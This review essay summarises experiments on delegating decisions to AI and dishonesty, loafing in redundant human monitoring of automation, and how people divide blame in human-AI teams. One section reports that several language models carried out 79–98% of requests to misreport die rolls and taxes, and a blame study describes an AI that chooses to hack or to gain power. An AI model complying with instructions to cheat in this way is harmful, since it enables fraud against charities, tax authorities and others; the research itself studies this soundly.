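Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025), in *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*, removed this privacy to classify each person. They ran 13 experiments, most of them with this task. Participants saw the rolls on a computer screen, so the researchers could compare every report with the true number. Everyone saw the same ten rolls, totalling 35. At one cent per point, an honest participant earned 35 cents and one who reported ten sixes earned 60. People tend to be more honest in this version than with a physical die.

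### Rules, examples and goals

In the first study, 597 Americans either reported the rolls themselves or had to delegate the reports to a simple program. The second study had 801 participants, and those offered a program could decline it. About half delegated, whichever program they were offered. The table gives the share who were honest among those who delegated and among those who had no machine.

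| How the participant reported | Honest | 95% interval, first study | 95% interval, second study |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entered each number herself | about 95% | 90–98% | 93–99% |
| Told the program what to report for each of the six numbers | about 75% | 67–81% | 67–84% |
| Chose one of three sets of example reports to train the program | about 50% | 43–60% | 37–58% |
| Set a dial between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit" | about 15% | 8–19% | 10–25% |

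Köbis and colleagues explain these differences by noting that people pass up dishonest profits partly because they don't want to see themselves, or be seen by others, as dishonest. Someone who writes the rule "if the die shows 1, report 6" has spelled out the lie. But turning a dial towards profit sounds like ordinary business, and the program works out which numbers to change, so the person can tell herself that she never asked it to lie. This fits Didion and colleagues' finding that people who instruct a computer claim an outcome as their own mainly when their instruction was specific.

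Vagueness can't explain the first drop, from 95% to 75%, because the rules were explicit. Köbis and colleagues had not expected this drop. It may have occurred because participants reporting for themselves have to lie each time, with the true number in front of them, whereas those setting a rule decide only once.

The dial also made cheating easier for reasons largely unrelated to vagueness. Only one of its seven settings counted as honest, so people choosing at random would have appeared honest 14% of the time, close to the observed figure. They probably didn't choose at random, but even a slight turn of the dial counted as partial cheating. The differences between conditions remained when the researchers analysed the size of the reports instead, though careless use of the dial would inflate those too. Participants may also have thought that any setting the researchers offered was allowed.

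Another study supports this last suspicion. Köbis and colleagues had 390 people write instructions in their own words, so they could be as vague as they liked. Participants reported that they had meant to request cheating in only 25% of the instructions, about the same as with explicit rules. Independent raters put the figure at 40%, still lower than with the training examples or the dial. Perhaps people are more willing to choose a dishonest option than to write a dishonest request.

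### Human and machine delegates

Each of the 390 participants wrote one instruction for a person and one for a chatbot, and they did not ask the chatbot for reliably more cheating. In a second task, 695 people earned money by sorting numbers and then had their income reported for a 35% tax that went to the Red Cross. On average, they wanted a human delegate to declare 85.0% of their income and a machine to declare 82.9%. The difference was statistically reliable but small, and raters who read the instructions saw no difference in honesty.

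The large effects in the first two studies therefore come from the interface, measured against people doing the task themselves. Neither study had a human delegate who received a dial setting, and a manager can give an employee an equally vague instruction to "maximise profit". The clearest sign that the machine itself mattered comes from a supplementary study in which people chose a delegate after seeing its past reports. They preferred dishonest delegates, whether human or machine, but were more likely to choose a fully dishonest machine than a fully dishonest person.

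Language models followed instructions to cheat much more often than people did. Köbis and colleagues gave the die-roll instructions to language models and to 975 people, who earned a bonus for matching what the writer had wanted. Nearly all the people and models obeyed honest instructions. When told to cheat fully, about half of the people reported honestly, even though it cost them money. GPT-4, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet complied with 98% of such requests and Llama 3.3 with 79%. Across the die-roll and tax tasks, people carried out roughly 25% to 40% of the requests for full cheating, and the models roughly 60% to 95%. The gap remained when people received the instructions meant for machines and vice versa.

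These models date from 2023 and 2024, so the rates may not hold for current ones. Warnings reduced compliance. The most effective warning was an explicit ban on misreporting at the end of the user's instruction, which a user who wants to cheat is unlikely to add.

A human delegate who refuses to lie prevents the lie even if the person giving the order feels no responsibility. In the die-roll study, 55 of the instructions written for machines asked for full cheating. People complying at the highest human rate would have carried out 22 of them, and a model complying at 98% would have carried out 54. Delegating to machines can therefore increase dishonesty without changing how responsible anyone feels.

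### Punishment for delegated decisions

There is good evidence that people also delegate unpleasant decisions to one another partly to escape blame. In *Shifting the Blame*, Bartling and Fischbacher (2012) put students in Zurich into groups of four to share 20 points. The first player could give everyone 5 points, or keep 9, give the second player 9 and leave the other two with 1 each. In some sessions, the first player could also hand this choice to the second, who then had to make it. One of the two remaining players could sometimes spend a point to take up to 7 points away from the others.

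When the second player made the unfair choice, the punishment fell mainly on that player rather than the first. First players delegated three times as often when punishment was possible as when it wasn't. Enough second players chose unfairly to make delegating the most profitable option for the first player. In a ten-round version, the pattern of punishment did not change with experience, and delegation became more common.

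In another version, the first player could delegate only to a computerised die, which chose the unfair split 40% of the time. Delegating to the die also reduced the first player's punishment, but by less than delegating to a person did. A die can't be blamed, so people seem to be punished somewhat less merely because they didn't make the final choice.

Bartling and Fischbacher treat punishment as a measure of responsibility, but it measures how responsible other people hold a player. They did not ask the first players how responsible they felt. The threefold rise in delegation does show that expecting less blame can be enough to make people delegate.

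It is less certain that a machine offers the same protection. Hüholt and Szech (2026), in *Trusting machines with morality*, cite an experiment by Feier and colleagues in which people were punished less for a bad outcome if they had delegated the task to a machine rather than a person. But Gogoll and Uhl found that observers rewarded people less for delegating to a computer, whatever the outcome. In *Adverse reactions to the use of large language models in social interactions*, people were about as generous when someone had chosen to let a language model decide as when the model had taken over at random.

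### Sharing a selfish choice with a computer

Kirchkamp and Strobel (2018), in *Sharing Responsibility with a Machine*, asked participants how responsible they felt, which Bartling and Fischbacher had not done. The participants, mostly students in Jena, chose once between an equal split, with 5 units for everyone, and a selfish one, with 6 for the person deciding and 1 for the recipient. Some decided alone, while others decided with a second person or a computer, and the selfish split went ahead only if both chose it. Participants knew that the computer chose the selfish split as often as people in an earlier session had. They rated their responsibility from 0 to 100 before learning the outcome.

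People who decided with another person felt 14 points less responsible for the outcome than those who decided alone (95% interval 8 to 20). People who decided with a computer gave ratings another 2 points lower, but this difference was not reliable. The abstract's claim of no effect on perceived responsibility is true only of the comparison between human and computer partners. In these data, sharing the decision with a computer reduced felt responsibility about as much as sharing it with a person, although Kirchkamp and Strobel had expected a smaller reduction with a computer.

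Neither guilt nor the share of selfish choices differed reliably between conditions. With about 60 deciders in each condition, the experiment could have missed a modest difference in behaviour. Hüholt and Szech cite the study as evidence that sharing a decision with AI makes people more selfish, but the 2018 results don't establish that, because they show a clear drop in felt responsibility but no clear change in behaviour.

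People did behave differently in *Strategic delegation of moral decisions to AI*, where those who involved an AI in dividing $10 gave less. The AI was ChatGPT, which carried out the transfer by telling the recipient a payment code, and about 35% of participants used it although it made the experiment much longer. The AI didn't necessarily make them stingier, because people who already planned to give little may have preferred to have something else deliver the news. Generous people used the AI more, which counts against this explanation, unless they were the ones most embarrassed by a small gift. Users also held the AI more responsible, but that doesn't show that they felt less responsible themselves.

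Delegation can also improve behaviour. *Delegation to artificial agents fosters prosocial behaviors in the collective risk dilemma* reports more cooperation when people delegated to artificial agents in a game where players try to avert a shared loss. In that game, choosing an agent may work as a commitment to cooperate.

### Who delegates a donation to an AI?

Hüholt and Szech, at the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology, removed the selfish motive. Participants chose between a $5 donation for a mosquito net for one child and a $7 donation for vitamin A supplements for seven children. They could also leave the decision to a delegate, but then they would never learn the result. The delegate was an AI for half of the participants and another participant for the other half.

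In the first study, with 800 people, 17% delegated to the AI and 6.75% to the person. In larger German and American samples, 27.8% delegated to the AI and 18.3% to the person. Gogoll and Uhl's participants mostly picked a human delegate over a computer, which seems to conflict with these results, but they were choosing between the two delegates. The Karlsruhe participants were offered only one delegate and chose between using it and deciding for themselves.

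The participants' explanations suggest that wanting to hand over responsibility had little to do with the AI's greater appeal. In the first study, 12 of those who delegated to a person (44%) gave this reason, as did 13 of those who delegated to the AI (19%). The AI group was larger mainly because 30 of its members thought the delegate would make a better decision, compared with one in the other group.

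Hüholt and Szech suspect that this belief is partly an excuse. In the second study, some participants knew that the donation was hypothetical. Those who could delegate to an AI rated its moral ability at 2.81 out of 5 when the donation was real and 2.63 when it wasn't. People with a human delegate rated AI at 2.47 either way. People facing a real decision may have had a reason to think well of the AI, or they may just have thought harder about it. The difference is small, and all these averages are below the middle of the scale.

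Real consequences also made people more likely to delegate to the AI (30% against 26%) but less likely to delegate to a person (16% against 21%). Hüholt and Szech had not predicted the drop in delegation to a person. If people delegate because they find responsibility burdensome, a real donation should have increased both kinds of delegation. Perhaps participants were reluctant to let a stranger decide about real money.

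People who delegated rated their responsibility 0.76 points lower on a five-point scale than people who decided for themselves, and this gap was 0.24 points wider when the delegate was an AI. But people who kept the decision also rated themselves 0.16 points more responsible when the alternative was an AI, so people who delegated to an AI rated themselves only about 0.08 points less responsible than other delegators. Participants chose whether to delegate, so delegating may have made them feel less responsible, or people who felt less responsible may have delegated more. The lower ratings may also be accurate, since delegators didn't make the decision themselves.

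### From conduct to feeling

Köbis, Bonnefon and Rahwan (2021) warned in *Bad machines corrupt good morals* that machine delegates may let people profit from unethical acts while still feeling good about themselves. The die-roll experiments support the part of this warning about conduct, but not the part about feelings. At the end of the experiments, Köbis and colleagues asked exploratory questions about how guilty and how responsible participants felt, and found no clear interpretation of the answers. If diffusion of responsibility had driven the fall in honesty from 95% to 15%, the ratings should have shown some sign of it. They might not have captured it because people gave them after cheating, when they had a reason to adjust them. Kirchkamp and Strobel found the reverse, with lower ratings but no reliable change in behaviour, so a change in one can't be inferred from a change in the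 other.

Expecting less blame is a weaker motive in the die-roll task than in Zurich, because no other player could punish anyone. It may still have some effect, since participants knew that the researchers could see their answers, and typing a 6 under a displayed 2 is a more obvious lie than setting a dial. Cohn and colleagues had earlier found that people cheated about three times as much when they dealt with a machine instead of a person, even without delegating anything, which suggests that being seen by someone matters.

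People may also delegate to avoid knowing exactly what the delegate will do. The dial allows this, but some evidence suggests that participants understood the machines well enough. When Köbis and colleagues showed the training examples to a separate group, the group's most common prediction of what the program would report was correct. In the ChatGPT experiment, people knew exactly how much the recipient would get. In the Karlsruhe study, delegating always meant not learning the outcome, so a wish not to know may have attracted people to both delegates, but it can't easily explain why they preferred the AI. Researchers could test this motive by showing people the ten false reports before they confirm a dial setting. If people cheat because they would rather not know, many should turn the dial back.

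In the Max Planck Institute for Human Development's *Tempted to cheat?*, Nils Köbis describes a follow-up led by Neele Engelmann. He reports that explaining how the system worked did not reduce unethical use, but people were less likely to misuse a setting called "maximize cheating" than one called "maximize profit". The setting's name therefore probably matters more than whether people understand the system.

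## Two checkers and one automated system: effort in redundant monitoring

Organisations that use an automated system often have someone check its work, and may add a second checker in case the first misses an error. For example, two pilots monitor an autopilot, and two radiologists may read the same breast X-ray. Engineers call this human redundancy, by analogy with the backup parts that keep a machine running when another part fails. But unlike a backup part, a checker who knows that a colleague will also look may look less carefully.

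### How much a second checker can add

Suppose a checker working alone finds 90% of a system's faults and misses 10%. If two checkers each find 90% and their misses are independent, both miss the same fault only 0.1 × 0.1 = 1% of the time. But if sharing the job makes both less careful, so that each finds only 70%, the pair misses 0.3 × 0.3 = 9%, hardly better than one careful person. The pair does worse than the single checker if each misses more than √0.1, or about 32%, of the faults.

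When individual checkers are already very good, it takes little loafing to make a second one useless. If a lone checker finds a share *p* of the faults, each member of a pair must find at least 1 − √(1 − *p*) for the pair to match her. If she finds 50%, they need only 29% each, so each can find about two fifths fewer faults than she does before the pair loses its advantage. If she finds 99%, they need 90% each, which is a drop of only 9%.

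The calculation also assumes that the two checkers make unrelated mistakes. They often look at the same display, though, and both will miss any fault it doesn't show. Suppose 5% of all faults are hidden from both checkers, and each still finds 90% of all faults. Each then misses 5 of every 95 visible faults. If these misses are independent, both checkers miss the same visible fault in about 0.3% of all cases, so together they miss about 5.3% of all faults. If *s* is the hidden share and *p* is the share of all faults each checker finds, the pair misses *s* + (1 − *s* − *p*)²/(1 − *s*).

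| Each checker finds | Pair misses if errors are independent | Pair misses if 5% of faults are hidden from both |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 1% | 5.3% |
| 80% | 4% | 7.4% |
| 70% | 9% | 11.6% |
| 60% | 16% | 17.9% |

With these hidden faults, two checkers who each catch 70% of faults miss more between them than one checker who catches 90%. To match the single checker, each of the two now has to catch 73%, up from 68%. Extra effort can't bring the pair's misses below 5% of faults.

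Cymek, Jahn and Manzey (2016), in *Monitoring and Cross-Checking Automation*, describe a model by Scott Sagan, who studies nuclear security, in which social loafing lowers each person's reliability by about 15% with every additional crew member. In this model, two or three people are more reliable than one, but a large enough crew is less reliable than a single operator. The 15% is an assumption, and experiments are needed to measure how much effort people withdraw.

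### Pairs in a cockpit and a chemical plant

*Automation bias and errors* (Skitka, Mosier and colleagues, 2000) compared two-person crews with people working alone. Crews were as prone as individuals to follow wrong automated instructions (errors of commission) and to miss problems that the automation did not flag (errors of omission). The researchers also trained some participants to recognise automation bias, which reduced errors of commission but not of omission. Perhaps the training was harder to apply to omissions because nothing on the display signalled when to use it.

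Cymek and colleagues report that a 2001 study of aircrews by Kathleen Mosier, Linda Skitka and colleagues again found no clear advantage for crews over individuals. Two independent people should do better than one unless each becomes much less careful, so the crew members must have reduced their effort, made the same mistakes, or both. Researchers can't tell which from error counts and have to record how often each person checks.

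In a 2007 study by Domeinski and colleagues, participants monitored an automated process while doing other tasks, believing they were working either alone or with a crewmate. Those with a crewmate checked the automation less often and ran a higher risk of missing its failures. The researchers did not compare the combined performance of two people with that of one. People working alone had checked so thoroughly that a pair could hardly have done better.

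Cymek, Jahn and Manzey made that comparison with 36 people, nearly all students, who ran a simulated chemical plant for 48 minutes. They ordered supplies using mental arithmetic, changed coolant by opening and closing valves, and monitored software that controlled the reaction chambers. On each of 144 monitoring trials, the software reported a chamber's state, such as "temperature high", and the action it would take. To verify the report, a participant had to click on two raw readings. If she clicked on nothing for five seconds, the chamber disappeared. The researchers had warned participants that the software was imperfect, but it never failed.

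Some participants believed that a crewmate at the next workstation was monitoring the same chambers and that only their joint result counted. They fully checked an average of 85 trials, compared with 112 for people working alone. The gap widened during the session, as people working alone checked slightly more and those with a crewmate slightly less. When the researchers combined each pair's records, they found that 125 trials had been checked by at least one member. This did not differ reliably from the 112 for people working alone (*p* = 0.18), and Cymek and colleagues conclude that loafing can cancel out the gain from a second person.

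That conclusion is too strong for the data. Two independent people checking as often as the solo participants would have covered about 137 trials, so loafing removed only about half of the pairs' possible gain. With so few pairs, a real advantage could easily fail to reach significance. The published degrees of freedom also suggest that the analysis counted each pair twice, which makes the comparison look more precise than it was.

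Participants with a crewmate knew that they were not solely responsible for the monitoring, and their effort fell. But they did not report feeling less liable or less motivated than people working alone.

In *Redundant Automation Monitoring* (2018), Dietlind Cymek reports two further experiments in which the automation did fail. People who worked with a partner and expected no individual feedback checked less and found 25% fewer failures than people working alone. Even their combined performance was no better than one person's.

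By the formula above, a 25% drop cancels the advantage of two independent checkers only if a lone checker finds more than about 89% of failures. So either the solo participants were very good, partners tended to miss the same failures, or the experiments were too small to detect a modest advantage.

### Inspecting circuit boards after a robot

People working with a robot might loaf as they would with a partner, or they might just trust it too much as a tool. In *Lean back or lean in* (Cymek, Truckenbrodt and Onnasch, 2023), participants searched 320 pictures of circuit boards for cracks, scratches and soldering faults. The pictures were blurred except inside a small square that moved with the mouse, so the researchers could record how much of each board a participant uncovered and for how long.

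Participants in one group worked alone. The others believed that Panda, an industrial robot arm, had already inspected their boards, and they saw its red marks around defects. They had watched it move a camera over some boards and could hear it working behind a partition. The researchers had scripted the marks, which covered all 72 defects in the first three quarters of the session but left out 5 of the last 24.

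The 42 people in the analysis searched about equally hard whether or not they worked with the robot. On average, both groups uncovered between 87.5% and 92% of each picture. Both started at about 19 seconds per picture and sped up to about 11. But people working alone found 4.2 of the 5 defects that the robot missed, while those working with it found only 3.3.

Both groups also said afterwards that they had put a lot of effort into the search, done a very good job and felt responsible for the task, with no significant differences between the groups' ratings. Cymek and colleagues suggest that people working with the robot kept moving the square over the boards but paid less attention to what it revealed. They compare this to pilots who look at a display but don't notice that the autopilot is in the wrong mode.

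The difference in detection is less certain than the published *p*-value of 0.029 suggests. That value fits a one-sided test, and a two-sided test would give about 0.07. The researchers also advertised the two conditions as separate studies, one on human-robot collaboration and one on visual inspection, so the students who signed up for each may have differed. The statistical tests of search time and area left out the last quarter, the only part in which Panda missed anything. However, the published averages show no obvious gap in search time in that quarter.

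Even if the difference is real, it may have little to do with teamwork. By the last quarter, people working alone had found dozens of defects, while those with the robot had gone through 240 pictures without a single unmarked defect. Cymek (2024) notes in *Effects of blinded and nonblinded sequential human redundancy on inspection effort* that people often miss things they rarely find. This low-prevalence effect could lower detection even if people never thought of the work as shared. Researchers could separate this effect from that of teamwork by giving people working alone equally few defects to find.

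The second inspection still helped, even though it was less attentive. Panda marked 91 of the 96 defects, and an average participant added 3.3 more, so together they would have found 98% if the participant left Panda's correct marks in place. People working alone found about 80%. If the participants with the robot had been as attentive as those working alone, they and the robot would together have found 99%.

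Other evidence on loafing with machines is mixed. Cymek and colleagues describe an experiment by Onnasch and Panayotidis in which people filled gift bags with cotton balls, either alone or with a human or robot partner. Neither partner changed how many bags people filled or how many mistakes they made, although participants tended to report the least effort when working with the robot. *Collaborating with Virtual Assistants in Organizations* and similar work examine whether people also loaf when they work with software. In *Idle Minds*, the effect of an AI teammate on loafing varied across experiments.

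Inuwa-Dutse, Toniolo and colleagues use a broader term, "algorithmic loafing", for following a machine's recommendations out of reluctance to analyse them (*Algorithmic loafing and mitigation strategies in Human-AI teams*). It overlaps with automation bias and doesn't require a shared task. Someone who reviews an AI's answer after a colleague has approved it could be relying on the AI, the colleague or both. Researchers could give different reviewers the same flawed answer and tell some that nobody had checked it, some that a person had, and some that another model had. If reviewers became less careful only when they thought a person had approved the answer, trust in the AI that wrote it could not explain the difference.

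### When pairs find more

Pairs clearly outperformed individuals in Cymek's 2024 experiments. Participants searched 320 noisy images resembling mammograms for the letter E while ignoring the letter F. One image in ten contained an E. A coloured frame appeared as a warning when they were taking too long, but they could keep searching.

The first experiment used data from 60 people. Some worked alone, and the others believed they were the first or second inspector in a team. Neither inspector saw the other's results. In the second experiment, which used data from 57 people, second inspectors saw marks that seemed to come from their partner. The marks were correct for three quarters of the session. In the last quarter they disappeared, leaving nine unmarked targets.

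| Average result | Alone | First inspector | Second inspector | Pair combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Results hidden: targets found out of 9 | 3.6 | 4.5 | 4.1 | 6.4 |
| Marks passed on: targets found out of 9, last quarter | 3.2 | 4.0 | 3.1 | 6.1 |
| Marks passed on: seconds per image | 7.6 | 8.9 | 7.0 | 16.0 |
| Marks passed on: false alarms in the session | 1.6 | 3.8 | 0.4 | 4.3 |

When results stayed hidden, inspectors in teams searched as long as people working alone and found at least as many targets. When the first inspector's marks were passed on to the second, second inspectors spent less time searching than first inspectors, but not reliably less than people working alone. This difference may therefore be due as much to extra effort by the first inspectors, who knew somebody would see their marks, as to loafing by the second.

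Pairs also had more room for improvement than in the chemical plant, because a second checker helps more when the first is likely to miss a lot. Lone inspectors found about 40% of the targets in the first experiment, so each member of a pair needed to find only 22% for the pair to match them. In the plant, people working alone checked 78% of trials, so each partner had to check about 53%.

The combined scores don't fully represent a real double inspection, however. The computers were not connected, and Cymek paired the participants during the analysis. Second inspectors saw scripted marks instead of their partner's, so their partner's actual misses could not mislead them. The experiment therefore could not measure a shared error that may occur in real inspections, when the second person takes an unmarked area to mean there is nothing to find and misses the same target as the first.

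### Loafing, saving effort or compensating

People may withdraw effort because nobody can tell what each of them contributed, and the 2018 experiments give good evidence for this. When participants in pairs expected individual feedback, each checked the automation and found failures about as well as people working alone, and together the pairs did better than individuals. These participants still had a partner who could catch what they missed, so having a partner doesn't by itself reduce effort.

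But hiding individual contributions doesn't always lead to loafing. In Cymek's first experiment, participants knew that only their joint performance would count, yet they worked as hard as people working alone. Cymek describes a 2022 study with Dietrich Manzey that found the same thing in a simulated chemical plant when inspectors could not see each other's results. That task also required people to do several things at once, so a lighter workload can't be the only reason people didn't loaf.

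Making people accountable may not be enough either. Mosier, Skitka and Heers tested pilots in a simulated cockpit where the automation could mislead them. Telling pilots that they would be accountable had no significant effect on performance. Pilots who said they felt accountable double-checked the automation more and made fewer errors, but the researchers found this only in a later analysis. Conscientious pilots may be more likely both to feel accountable and to check.

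A checker who makes less effort when a reliable partner has already checked may be making a sensible choice. Suppose the first inspector finds 95% of faults and the second finds 80% of the rest. The second inspector raises the share of faults found by only four percentage points, although the same search would have found 80% of the faults if she had worked alone. As in the volunteer's dilemma, her effort adds less because somebody else has probably done the job.

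A 1997 study by Conte and Jacobs, which Cymek also describes, fits this account. People who checked a document after a highly reliable colleague spent less time on it and missed more errors, but those who followed a less reliable colleague did not. In the 2022 plant study, people who saw the ratings of a highly reliable first inspector also checked much less. If they were shifting effort to where it was more useful, they should have worked harder on the task that was theirs alone, but they didn't. They may have preferred to rest, which could be reasonable for them but still leave faults in the product. Even so, pairs in that study found more faults than individuals.

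When a partner is weak, people may instead work harder to make up for it, which psychologists call social compensation. Domeinski and colleagues reported some evidence of this. It may also explain why, in Marija Bertović's work on ultrasonic inspection of metal parts, second inspectors did not find fewer flaws when told that their colleague was highly experienced. That colleague had found only 66% of the flaws, and the inspectors could see that their own work was needed. People rarely have that reason to work harder when their partner is a nearly perfect machine, such as Panda in the circuit-board experiment, which made no mistakes until the last quarter.

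These accounts can all be partly right. Feedback matters when people would otherwise be anonymous, and the partner's record affects how useful they think their own effort is. An experiment that varied both could show whether people who check after a nearly perfect partner still work hard when they know someone will examine their own results.

It is less clear whether feeling less responsible makes people loaf. *Collaborating with Virtual Assistants in Organizations* describes an experiment by Alnuaimi and colleagues in which 140 people brainstormed in 32 teams using group software. Diffusion of responsibility, along with blaming others and dehumanising them, statistically explained part of the link between team size or distance and loafing. This supports the idea more directly than the monitoring experiments do, but brainstorming is a different task, and the statistical link doesn't prove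 that the feeling came first. People who contributed little may also say that others were responsible to excuse their own lack of effort.

### Double checks in hospitals

In many hospitals, one nurse calculates a patient's drug dose and a second nurse repeats the calculation. Cymek cites two interview studies on this practice, one with children's nurses. According to these studies, individual staff may feel less responsible and make less effort when they know that a colleague will check too. Nurses may also skip the second check when busy or defer to a senior colleague. Deferring to authority is closer to displacement of responsibility than to diffusion, and it would make the two checks less independent even if both nurses worked hard.

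The interviews identify problems that a simple laboratory task leaves out, such as seniority, but they can't show how often a double check stops a wrong dose, or whether one careful nurse would do so as often. To find out, researchers would need to observe the checks and record the errors that get through.

Studies comparing one radiologist with two in breast-cancer screening have had mixed results. According to Cymek, some found that two detected slightly more cancers than one, while another found no difference. In a further study, a high rate of false alarms outweighed the extra cancers found. None of these studies measured how hard each radiologist looked, so loafing is only one possible reason for the small gains.

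Hospitals can also choose whether the second radiologist sees the first one's findings. In a Dutch study, detection was marginally better when the findings were hidden, but there were slightly more false alarms. Cymek's second inspectors likewise raised very few false alarms when they could see a partner's marks. Showing the second radiologist the findings may therefore spare some healthy women further tests, but it risks missing a few more cancers.

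## When working with an AI raises the responsibility people accept

*AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-human teams* (Nyilasy, Bastian and colleagues, 2026) reports four studies, with 1,801 people in total, in which participants assigned more responsibility for a mistake to the human member of a team when the teammate was an AI than when it was another human. We might have expected someone who works with an AI to blame it when something goes wrong, because people often put in less effort when a colleague will check the same work, and they rate themselves as less responsible after following orders or a machine's advice.

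### Mistakes at a bank

All four studies used short stories about a bank. In the first, participants imagined working in the loan department with either a colleague or an AI system. Together they checked payslips and identity documents and decided how much each client could borrow. Participants then learned that clients had complained of discrimination, because their loan limits had depended on their backgrounds instead of their ability to repay. An internal audit held the team responsible. Participants were not told which of the two had made the mistake or who had the final say.

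Participants moved a slider between "You" and the teammate to show who was more responsible. The later studies averaged three such sliders, one each for whom the outcome mainly depended on, who was most responsible and who should take most of the punishment. A score of 50 is an even split, and a higher score means more responsibility for the person being judged.

In the second study, participants judged an "Employee 1" instead of themselves. In the serious version, the team had falsified clients' finances and lent them more than they could repay. In the minor version, it had mixed up file numbers and made extra work for another team. In the third study, participants again imagined being the employee, in a team that had misjudged clients' finances. The fourth study used the discrimination story again, and participants imagined either themselves or someone called Jo in the job.

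| Study | People | Person judged | Score with an AI teammate | Score with a human teammate | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 302 | Oneself | 47.8 | 40.8 | 7.0 |
| 2, serious harm | 602 in both versions | Employee 1 | 65.6 | 51.4 | 14.2 |
| 2, minor harm | | Employee 1 | 65.0 | 53.8 | 11.1 |
| 3 | 296 | Oneself | 58.9 | 48.5 | 10.4 |
| 4, other | 601 in both versions | Jo | 64.1 | 55.1 | 9.0 |
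| 4, self | | Oneself | 55.6 | 45.3 | 10.3 |

The effects range from 0.24 to 0.71 standard deviations. The largest gap, 14.17 points, is probably a misprint for 13.17, though the effect is clear either way. Nyilasy and colleagues give the average for the AI team as 65.59 in their overview but 64.59 in their results, and the published test value fits the lower figure.

Individual ratings varied widely around these averages. In the serious version of the second study, ratings had a standard deviation of about 11 points with a human teammate and 23 with an AI. Most people seem to have split responsibility roughly evenly between two humans because they had no reason to do otherwise, but they disagreed about the AI. If the ratings followed a bell curve, about a quarter of participants gave the AI more than half of the responsibility. In the first study, participants on average even assigned slightly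 more responsibility to the AI than to themselves.

### A share or an amount?

A slider with one party at each end measures how people divide responsibility, not how much they accept. In an invented example, a loan officer rates her own responsibility and her colleague's at 60 out of 100 each, an even split. With an AI in the colleague's place, she rates her own at 55 and the AI's at 35. Her share has risen from 50% to 61%, about as much as in the bank studies, yet she feels less responsible. The slider could show the same rise if she had accepted more responsibility.

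The punishment question adds to the problem. A bank can't punish an AI by dismissing it or cutting its bonus, so participants may have assigned the punishment to the human because there was no one else to punish. That can't be the whole explanation, because the first study found a gap of 7 points without asking about punishment.

Nyilasy and colleagues argue that an even split would have been the rational answer, and that participants who blamed themselves had done nothing wrong. But in the story, the audit found the team at fault, and nothing showed that either member was blameless. Participants who assumed the employee could overrule the AI had good reason to hold the employee more responsible.

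### Perceived autonomy

Nyilasy and colleagues attribute the effect to perceived autonomy, or how free each team member seems to be to make decisions. People hold someone less responsible for an act when orders or a narrow job left that person little choice. If they see an AI as confined by its instructions, training data and safety limits, they will hold the human more responsible, because the human could have questioned or overridden the decision.

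To test this, participants in the second study used a similar slider to rate which team member had more freedom, independence and say in the work. Employee 1 scored about 71 with an AI teammate and 53 with a human. Differences in perceived autonomy statistically accounted for 5.3 of the 12.2 points (about 44%) that the AI teammate added to Employee 1's responsibility score.

This evidence is weaker than it appears because the researchers measured autonomy without varying it, and they asked about it after participants had assigned responsibility. To be consistent, someone who had just put most of the responsibility on Employee 1 may have described that person as more independent.

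They also tested two other explanations. In the third study, participants did not reliably feel that an AI teammate threatened their self-worth more than a human one did, and those who felt more threatened accepted less responsibility. In the fourth, participants thought the AI had less of a mind than a colleague, but this did not predict how they divided responsibility. However, participants rated the teammate's mind on a separate seven-point scale, whereas the autonomy questions used the same kind of slider as the responsibility questions. This shared format may partly explain why autonomy predicted responsibility and mind did not.

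### Judging oneself and judging Jo

The fourth study tested whether the effect holds when people have to take the blame themselves, and it did. An AI teammate raised the human's share by about 10 points when participants judged themselves and 9 when they judged Jo, a difference that was not reliable.

Nyilasy and colleagues say that the effect outweighs people's tendency to excuse themselves, but the ratings still show that tendency. Participants gave themselves about 8 points less than they gave Jo when the teammate was an AI and 10 less when it was a human. The two influences add up, and because they are about equally large, participants with an AI teammate gave themselves almost the same share (55.6) as Jo received with a human teammate (55.1).

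*Artificial Intelligence in Human Domains* (Hüholt, 2026) reports that in an experiment by Dong and Bocian (2024), people attributed more responsibility to an AI for their own transgressions than for other people's. Participants in the fourth bank study did the same, but they shifted just as much responsibility onto a human colleague. The AI in Dong and Bocian's experiment may therefore have been convenient to blame, but no more so than a person would have been.

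### Blame from outsiders

Rating each party on a separate scale avoids the problem with the slider. Carro and Lagnado (2026), in *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, had people read about a theft from hacked bank accounts and rate each party's blame from 0 to 100. In some versions, a human gave an instruction and an AI carried out the theft, and in others the roles were reversed. The instruction was either to make money by hacking or just to make money, and in the second case the party carrying it out chose to hack.

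| Role in the theft | Blame if human | Blame if AI |
|---|---|---|
| Ordered the hacking | 87 | 57 |
| Hacked as instructed | 87 | 47 |
| Asked only for money | 50 | 26 |
| Chose to hack | 94 | 74 |

In every role, participants gave the human 20 to 40 points more blame than the AI. This supports the idea that people hold humans to a higher standard than machines for the same act. But the human and AI versions come from separate studies, so the participants may have differed in other ways.

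When the AI ordered the hacking and the human obeyed, participants blamed the human much more than the AI. In the coercion experiments, by contrast, people felt much less responsible when they followed a human's orders than when they chose freely. Following orders may seem a better excuse to the person who obeys than to an observer, but these studies can't establish that, because a reader judging a bank robber and a student judging her own key press differ in much more than their point of view.

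Participants sometimes blamed the AI more than the human. When a user asked only for money and the AI chose to hack, they rated the AI's blame at 74 and the user's at 50. This fits the autonomy account, but the user's request had also changed from criminal to innocent. In another version, the AI also set its own goal, which was to gain power. Its blame stayed at about 73, so more autonomy did not increase blame once the AI had chosen the crime itself.

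Carro and Lagnado also found that describing more contributors can reduce a user's blame. When they split the AI into a language model that planned the theft and a tool that carried it out, blame for a user who had asked only for money fell from 50 to 28. Ratings of the user also fell when the story included a developer who had skipped safety tests, while ratings of the AI hardly changed. Participants could have given everyone 100, so they did not have to blame one party less in order to blame another more.

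*Intelligence brings responsibility* (Longin, Bahrami and Deroy, 2023) found that observers can hold a person less responsible when an AI assists, even if the AI only gives warnings. The 746 participants read about a driver whose AI assistant was either inactive or gave warnings by voice or through vibrations in the steering wheel. They rated responsibility on a scale from −100 to 100. When the driver crashed, an active assistant lowered the driver's rating by 28 points and raised the AI's by 47. When the driver avoided the crash, an active assistant lowered the driver's rating by 43 points and raised the AI's by 137, to about the same level as the driver's. The AI received more credit than blame, although participants described it as a tool.

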